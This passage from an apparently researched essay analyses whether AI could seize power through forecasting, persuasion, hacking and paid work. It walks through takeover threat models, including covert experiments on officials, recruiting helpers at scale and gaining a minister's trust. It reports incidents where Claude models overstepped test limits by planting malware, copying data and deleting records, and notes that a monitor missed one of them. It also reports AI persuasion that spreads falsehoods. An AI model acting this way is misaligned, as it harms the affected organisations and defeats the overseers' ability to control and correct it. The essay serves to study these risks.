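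In August, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how far each side had beaten the market price:

| | Lead over the market, in Brier points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 0.022 | 0.006 to 0.040 |
| Superforecasters | 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.035 |

Cassi's score is better than the superforecasters' by only about 0.005. Because the two answered different questions, the uncertainty in both scores affects the comparison, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.02 in the superforecasters' favour to 0.03 in Cassi's. The superforecasters' score is based on just 57 market questions settled so far, so adding more AI entries would not make it more precise.

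### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the answer but also long experience of how these forecasters work. It objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and had little chance to update, whereas they usually discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in.

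The age of the human forecasts matters less because the Forecasting Research Institute scores them on questions from the same period. But people now have better tools, and the institute says its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The lack of teamwork is a bigger problem for testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they were most confident about teams. A commenter on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained instead that the comparison is unfair to the AI, because it sets a single AI against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its members. This complaint applies less to Cassi, whose system also combines several models.

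Another complaint is that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck, as a forecaster warns in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. This may have happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary board for dataset questions. Three had fallen back by mid-April. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that board. Luck is less likely to explain so many, although entries that use similar models on the same questions will tend to get lucky together.

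In April, superforecasters also led the best AI by a wide margin on market questions, which Good Judgment considers closer to what its clients ask. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives the scores as 80.3 and 75.8 on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The equivalent Brier scores are about 0.039 and 0.059. The AI took the lead at the end of June, and by August it had 76.6 to the superforecasters' 75.6. The superforecasters' forecasts hadn't changed, but Dominus found that their index had fallen because later market questions were harder, which lowered everyone's published score. Scores can therefore be compared on the same date, but not across months.

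The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline, but had published no results by early December. Good Judgment worries that the new round will just repeat the old design.

### How much comes from the market price

An AI can do quite well on market questions by repeating the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The institute also runs its own basic models with and without the price. According to Dominus, they typically score 68.1 on the Brier Index with it and 51.5 without it, barely better than the 50 they would get by always answering 50 percent. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average these models did worse than the price they were given.

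The strongest entrants use the market price more carefully. Bastani and colleagues describe how the late-2025 Cassi system compared its forecast with the market's and reconsidered if the two were far apart, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some cited them in their reasoning, so the prices gave the AI no special advantage. Both sides owe some of their accuracy to the people who traded in those markets.

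Dominus tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 did reliably worse. None did reliably better once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters would each count as reliably better than the market if tested alone, and Dominus thinks it is fair to test them that way because other people had already singled them out. His argument is more convincing for the superforecasters, because the institute singled out Cassi's system for having the best score, which may have been partly luck.

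The test was also harder than beating the price entrants saw, because it used the price from the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and about 0.008 Brier points more accurate. An AI that improved on the old price by 0.005 points would still have scored worse than the market. About a quarter of leaderboard entries scored better than Dominus's estimate for copying the old price, though he didn't test whether each lead was larger than chance would produce.

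Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI only matched the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better than the market before the September 2025 decision, putting the chance of a cut at 100 percent when the market was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but moving from 92 to 100 percent improves a Brier score by less than 0.01, and the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year.

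*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the investment firm Bridgewater, reports a better test of whether markets leave room for improvement. The researchers tried their AI on 1,610 questions from busy betting markets. The AI did slightly worse than the market, but a combination of the two did better than the market alone. If the price had already reflected everything anyone could predict, adding the AI's forecast shouldn't have helped. The questions had already been settled, so news from after the forecast date could have leaked into the AI's searches, although the researchers built a system to catch this.

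### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs matches that avoid several of ForecastBench's problems, because people and bots answer the same new questions at almost the same time. In the spring 2026 match, as Metaculus describes it, ten professionals with excellent records had three days for each of 99 questions and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots on the bot team by their results on other questions, so luck on the scored questions couldn't earn a bot a place.

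On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. If the bots give an event a 60 percent chance, the professionals give it 50 percent, and it happens, the bots gain about 18 points.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
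| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the summer result and the p-value of 0.935 from which the interval is calculated. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcomes about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. By the summer, the difference was well under 1 percent.

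Human professionals took the top four individual places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than a team of the ten best.

Results in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions a season, are similar but depend more on luck. Astral Codex Ten reported that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus users then put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15 percent. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August a bot was leading and bots held five of the top ten places.

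### Parity, superiority and a ceiling

Together, these results make a good case that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-term questions. The summer match on Metaculus is the strongest evidence, because the human competitors were current professionals who could work together.

Nobody has yet shown that AI forecasts better than expert forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote in November that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top people on traditional questions, but the professionals still had a tiny lead in the Metaculus results that followed. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore hasn't been refuted, but it has hardly been tested, because the bots were too weak until this year and because the prediction is about geopolitics, whereas the Metaculus questions include petrol prices and Tesla deliveries. Alexander guessed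 in July that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else. If so, a win for the bots on a mixed set of questions might not refute the prediction.

Parity with human forecasters is poor evidence that AI forecasting has a ceiling there, because scores that were going to keep improving would also pass through the human level. The bots gained only one point between spring and summer, which might be the start of a plateau, but Wilson found that the change was too small to distinguish from chance. More convincing evidence would be several generations of AI that got much better at mathematics and programming but no better at forecasting.

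Some evidence suggests that forecasts could be more accurate than they are now. Alur and colleagues got better forecasts by combining their AI with the market. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a study of about a million forecasting questions, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Even a crowd without such biases could be far less accurate than is possible. If half of a set of companies will go bankrupt, someone who says 50 percent for each is perfectly calibrated, but an accountant who had read their books could do much better.

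De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks the bots can still improve a lot. They can't open some web pages that people can read, and they sometimes misapply probability or miss connections. He used to think hard-to-quantify judgement would keep people ahead of the bots. Now he suspects people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, which is less of a problem for an AI that can do a week of his research in half an hour.

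Any further gains may be hard to see on ForecastBench. Dominus found that about half of its market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, where even a perfect forecaster can barely improve on the market's forecast. If a better AI improved its score by 0.02 on the uncertain half and not at all on the rest, its overall score would improve by only 0.01.

### From forecasting to planning

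An AI that wanted power would need forecasts to make plans, but it could often choose which predictions its plans depended on, whereas a contestant has to answer whatever the organisers ask. For example, an AI that wants a new law could avoid a scheme that works only if one party wins the election and pick one that works with either, so it wouldn't need to predict the result. A limit on how accurate forecasts can be is therefore less of an obstacle to power than it first appears.

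A takeover plan would probably be harder for an AI to forecast than the questions in these contests. Most of the questions settled so far ran for weeks or months, while the AI in *AI 2027* carries out its plan over more than two years in unprecedented conditions. Such a plan would also depend on predicting AI progress, which Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did solve one. An AI with inside knowledge of its own laboratory might do better, but it would have less information about its rivals.

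Plans also require conditional forecasts of what would happen if the planner took a given action. The Forecasting Research Institute tested these around late 2025 and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts there told Alexander that AI had probably improved but was still behind top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner about cause and effect. For example, an AI might notice that officials who read its briefings usually approve its requests. The briefings may persuade the officials, or it may be that only friendly officials read them. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

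Today's AI systems would be at a disadvantage here, but a widely used AI could learn about its own influence by experiment. It could send briefings to a random selection of officials and compare the results with those for officials who didn't receive them. This works for actions the AI can repeat many times without arousing suspicion, but it couldn't show whether an army would obey the AI during a coup.

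ForecastBench takes a single forecast for each market question, while a planner can change course as events unfold. For example, an AI might have to rely on one of two chip suppliers, one of which will go bankrupt in December. In January it could pick the survivor only 60 percent of the time, but by November it could do so 95 percent of the time. If switching suppliers is cheap, a bad forecast in January hardly matters. Revising plans therefore helps an AI compensate for a limit on long-range forecasting, and an AI that can reconsider thousands of decisions every hour benefits more than a committee does. The limit still applies to irreversible steps, such as releasing a weapon, and human opponents can revise their plans too.

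Contestants can't influence the outcomes they forecast, but an AI that already has power can. An adviser who drafts a minister's speech has less need to predict what the minister will say. This advantage grows as people trust the AI with more, so it helps least at the beginning. It also weakens if people react. Alur and colleagues point out that widely available AI forecasters could make financial markets harder to predict, because everyone acts on the forecasts. A government with a good forecasting bot could also anticipate some of an AI's moves, provided the bot was honest.

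AI can make far more forecasts than people can, even if it is no more accurate. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes, whereas a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Someone at Preseen told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange. Bots can search hundreds of markets a week for small mistakes that a person wouldn't have time to find. Astral Codex Ten reports that when Alexander asked whether the AI could multiply its money as much again and reach $200 billion, the answer was no, because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and similar bots were competing for the rest.

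## Experiments on whether AI persuades better than people

An AI that can't predict what an official will decide may still be able to influence the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do no better than skilled people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers have run many large experiments on AI persuasion, but nearly all of them tested easier forms of it.

### Four things called persuasion

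The word covers at least four achievements:

1. Shifting an opinion: after one conversation, a voter agrees a little more with a policy.
2. Changing behaviour: she signs a petition or gives money.
3. Gaining lasting trust: she asks for advice for months and acts on much of it without checking.
4. Making her act against her strong interests: she hands over her savings or lets a stranger into a secure network.

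Takeover stories mostly depend on lasting trust, such as the officials' trust in Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. Those officials eventually act against their strong interests without knowing it. It is much harder to get someone to do something she knows will ruin her than to get her to do it because an adviser she trusts calls it safe.

An AI with no standing might still need to get strangers to do things, such as rent it a server. Shifting opinions matters most to an AI trying to influence elections.

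### Early comparisons with people

Up to the spring of 2025, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. It found a Hedges' *g* of 0.02 in favour of AI, which was not statistically significant. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results), with a slight correction for small samples. A true *g* of 0.02 would mean that a random person in the group persuaded by AI was persuaded more than a random person in the group persuaded by humans about 50.6 percent of the time.

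The individual results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to how persuasive any particular model is. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven, participants read a single message and couldn't reply, which matters because AI is more persuasive in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

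*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a well-known study in the meta-analysis, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the other side's age, gender, education and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher than when they debated a human without it. Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than people.

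Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) fixed a statistical error behind the claim that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. The gap between GPT-4 with and without the information was not significant (*p* = 0.07). The study's instructions also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which later experiments suggest was a serious handicap.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The researchers randomly assigned persuaders to argue for a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers chose that answer 67.5 percent of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 59.9 percent when a human did. DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive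 than people overall, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers. The human persuaders were motivated, but they were ordinary members of an online survey panel.

### Champions and canvassers

Experiments with newer models have clearly favoured AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 19,145 people. In the part that included a human campaign video, the video raised support for an immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points, and four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. Campaigns would care about that result, but it isn't a fair test of persuasive skill, because a video lasting a minute at most can't answer objections.

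The best comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all weaker than the leading models of late 2026. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how many points their ratings shifted, compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political.

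| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of a survey panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, among people who began by opposing the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders.

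Forty-three debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points in the first round to 4.1 in the second. Their own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed. Its results were then the same as the debaters', give or take 1.7 points. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half.

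Per word, these models argued about as well as very good human debaters, and they won by saying more. That gives some support to the view that persuasive ability has a ceiling near the level of skilled humans. But nobody outside an experiment makes a chatbot type slowly, so a ceiling that held only at human typing speed would protect very few people.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

The largest study of what makes AI persuasive, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in 2025, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. The models ranged from a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. On average, models trained with ten times as much computation shifted opinions by 1.6 points more.

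Changes to a model after its main training could increase its persuasiveness more. An updated version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than one released less than eight months earlier, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's view most, had the AI draft at least a dozen replies each time, and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small open model that can run on a laptop as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

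Telling the AI to use plenty of facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be persuasive. Information about the individual added only about 0.4 points, which is another reason to doubt the early excitement about personalised arguments.

These findings don't show how to make models reliably more persuasive. The same fact-heavy instructions helped Claude but nearly halved GPT-5's effect when Chen and colleagues tested them. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues made a small model more persuasive by training it to imitate good arguments, a method that had added nothing in the larger study. Further training on which arguments people found more convincing made no difference.

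### Signs of a limit

At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation, adding ten points through computation alone would take about two million times as much. But the GPT-4o update shows that developers have methods that need less computation, so the slow gains from size don't establish a limit on how persuasive models can become.

Comparing the two large British studies also suggests that AI persuasion is improving slowly. The best version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points in the spring of 2025, and the six models in the debater experiments averaged about 13 or 14 over the following year. AI improved far more at mathematics and programming in the same period. However, the two studies used different issues and participants, and the later average includes GPT-4o.

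Reading speed may set a firmer limit. In the debater experiments, the slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the ordinary one made about 37, so about three times as many claims went with a gain of four points. If that pattern continued, another four points would take about 110 claims. At the same number of words per claim, that would be nearly 6,000 words, which would take about 25 minutes to read, while the conversations normally last 14 minutes. An AI could still improve by choosing better claims or by talking to people willing to listen longer.

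Tuning an AI to persuade also tends to make it less accurate. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The falsehoods seem to be a side effect, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. They would limit the AI's influence only if people noticed them, but in the debater experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

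The effects also fade. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the shift remained. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. This fading severely limits a campaign that reaches each voter once, but it matters less for an assistant that people talk to every day.

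Suppose someone talks to an AI once a month, each conversation shifts their view by another 10 points, and 40 percent of any shift survives each month. The total shift climbs towards 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, just after a conversation, and falls to about 7 before the next. This estimate is probably too high, since people may tire of the subject. No experiment has yet measured whether the effects of repeated political conversations with an AI build up this way.

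### From opinions to costly action

Changing what people do is a separate skill from changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

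Instructing the AI to use facts changed opinions the most but was the least effective way to get people to sign. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with it. An AI looking for human helpers might therefore do better to find sympathisers and urge them to act than to try to convert opponents.

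AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the debater study's last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on giving.

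But a signature or 21 pence is little to give. The quiz by Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing whether AI can make people act against their interests, because a wrong answer cost the quiz taker money. People working alone got 70 percent of the questions right, compared with 62 percent when a human argued for the wrong answer and 55 percent when Claude did. Claude therefore talked people out of a correct answer about twice as often as humans did. But it did so by deceiving them, the sums were small, and many people were unsure of the answers.

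No experiment in this literature has asked anyone to do something seriously harmful to themselves, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve one. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest has therefore not been properly tested.

### Months of contact

In experiments, researchers pay strangers to talk to an AI for a few minutes, but elsewhere people seek AI out themselves. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI daily. Hackenburg and colleagues consider getting people to pay attention one of the main obstacles to AI persuasion in practice, but these users already have their own reasons to do so.

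Some evidence suggests that people trust an AI more as they use it. In *Tailored to you*, participants came back to a chatbot for several sessions. They rated it as more competent and useful each time, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed misinformation with an AI over a month. They agreed with it in a little over 20 percent of cases at the start and 28.5 percent at the end, while their independent reasoning did not measurably improve. The AI may have been right, so their growing agreement isn't necessarily a mistake.

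There is less research on attachment. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. This changed whom they preferred to turn to for support, even when they had not chosen the AI themselves. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed users of Replika, a popular companion app, for three weeks, and notes that earlier trials of this kind lasted three to five weeks. None of these trials measured whether someone attached to a chatbot would take a serious risk because it asked, and none covered the years-long relationships that some users of companion apps already have.

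For a takeover, it matters more whether people who trust an AI can tell when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make judgments such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw its written explanation. The explanations made people follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their accuracy didn't improve, even though they learned the correct answer after every case. A minister who takes advice on a treaty may wait years for such feedback.

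People become warier when they catch an AI misleading them. In the quiz, Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. Quiz takers who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its later advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. Human persuaders saw no such drop. But Claude was arguing for the wrong answer about half the time. An adviser that misled people once in a thousand answers would give them far fewer chances to notice, and its long record of good advice would help offset any suspicion.

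An AI can also influence people without trying to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in five models' replies to everyday questions about subjects such as mental health and marketing. They found at least one in nearly every reply, compared with 63 percent of popular human replies on Reddit. Their definition is broad and counts giving a logical reason as a technique. The users were simulated, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But it suggests that slanted advice would be hard to detect by its style, because honest advice from the same AI would use the same techniques.

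### Would a ceiling matter?

The evidence no longer supports the view that AI can at best match skilled humans at changing opinions by text. AI has beaten champions who chose their own topics, and none of the 275 people in the first two debater experiments clearly outperformed it. But its lead is modest, and none of these experiments showed anything close to an AI that can talk anyone into anything. No experiment has yet tested whether AI can beat people face to face, or beat a persuader whom the listener already knows and trusts.

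Even if AI never became better than a good human salesman at getting people to act against their interests, contacting many people would still help it when any willing person would do. If one person in 10,000 would agree to run an errand for a suspicious stranger, an AI that contacted a million people would find about a hundred helpers. It would also alarm some of the others, and the platforms it used might block it, so this method works better for small favours than for secret ones.

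Scale helps much less when the AI needs one particular general or minister, who can refuse. The AI would then have to rely on that person's trust, and the experiments give little reason to think that earning it requires superhuman charm. People come to rely on a useful system and have trouble noticing its occasional errors. A limit on persuasive skill would therefore do little to stop an AI like Agent-5.

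## What present AI systems gain through networks and paid work

An AI that no official listens to could still try to break into computers, steal or earn money, and pay people to do physical work, using only software and an internet connection. Tests, accidents and one very large theft from 2026 give some idea of how much it could achieve this way.

### A company network for $168

The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. In the institute's later tests, a newer version took over that network in six of ten attempts and solved a second range in three of ten.

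The institute then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. The work took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Zero Energy follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in, as they had in earlier ranges. The institute published the first results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

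| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 80 percent would have only about a 7 percent chance of succeeding every time. The test conditions are a bigger source of doubt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three that helped the models: the institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

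The missing safeguards matter less for a takeover than for ordinary crime, because a developer may run its own copies of a model without them. The missing security team matters a great deal, because a real one would have had about fifteen hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra during a typical run, and the model had no reason to avoid detection.

Even so, an attacker could afford many failed attempts. If only one attempt in a hundred worked against a defended company, and each cost $168, a success would cost about $17,000 on average. But the attacker might not get a hundred attempts, since each failure could alert the defenders and lead them to fix the weakness.

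Tests on real software and hardware gave less dramatic results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none in the hardest group.

### Intrusions into real systems

Models have also broken into real organisations by accident. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, covering seven test runs of 10 to 34 hours each. In the tests, Claude models were asked to break into a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

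In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put malware in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model eventually got into a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped when it identified its targets as real, but it carried on in most reruns from earlier points in the test.

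Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had discounted good evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The incidents show that AI can get into live systems, but they provide little evidence of what a model with its own long-term plans would do there.

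AI systems can also sometimes work around a lack of money. During its run, Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. It failed, but then found a free email service that didn't require a number.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed any of this at the time. The company found three of the incidents by going back through 141,006 test runs, and it found the fourth, from January, only in August. It has since added live monitors that reliably catch this behaviour in its own tests. However, another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. OpenBrain has the same problem on a larger scale in *AI 2027*, where the overseers depend on what the AI tells them.

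Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test where the UK institute had given it internet access deliberately rather than through a misconfigured connection, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Ross McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, sees such incidents mainly as failures of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he argues that the security basics of the past thirty years still determine who gets hacked. The Zero Energy results, which came four months later, weaken his case somewhat, because that network had many of the basics and was breached anyway. But having somebody watch the network is also one of the basics, and Zero Energy lacked it.

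### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Defenders can use the same AI skills to find and repair flaws in their own software. The security firm VulnCheck, whose figures Clubic reported in November 2026, counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws in the year to mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. It credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

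Even if attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws found, doubling the number found while that share stays the same means they exploit twice as many. But attackers might have found many of the additional flaws later anyway, and people can now fix them first.

Whether flaws get fixed depends on who maintains the software. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year. Smaller projects have fewer people to do the work. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI listed 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 percent were therefore listed as fixed, although some of the reports were recent.

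A backlog like this helps anyone who knows what is in it, whether attack or defence has the advantage in the long run. A misaligned AI that had searched for the flaws would know all the ones it found, including any it had decided not to report.

### What AI can earn as a freelancer

Stealing is risky, so an AI might prefer to earn money. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of whether it could. It uses 240 real freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

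In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

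The rise came from both better models and changes to the tests. The mid-2026 tests gave agents more professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI to criticise the work before they handed it in. An AI trying to make money could use the same aids, so the result is just as relevant.

A rough calculation suggests that the last jump could matter commercially. The average project paid $633, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. With 15.8 percent of its work accepted, Fable 5 would have earned about $100 per attempt, less than its budget. At 41.3 percent, Fable 5.2 would earn about $261. This assumes that Fable 5.2 costs about as much to run, that the accepted projects pay as much on average as the rest, and that clients keep hiring a freelancer whose work they reject more than half the time.

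Even an AI that completed every project would earn only about $144,000. Professionals had spent over 6,000 hours on the projects, so the pay was about $24 an hour. Thousands of copies could take on far more work, but they would compete with one another and with everyone else's AI, and prices would fall.

Mazeika and colleagues also excluded physical work and projects that required dealing with people from the index, so agents never had to find a client, negotiate or chase a late payment, as freelancers do. Some of the failures would be hard for a client to forgive. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, misshapen block.

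Models still struggle with ordinary office work, which requires more context. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

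### Running a shop and hiring people

Running a business means doing all of this at once, with customers who may try to take advantage. In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The AI chose the stock, found suppliers and set prices. It paid people from Andon Labs, which helped set up the experiment, an hourly fee to restock the fridge.

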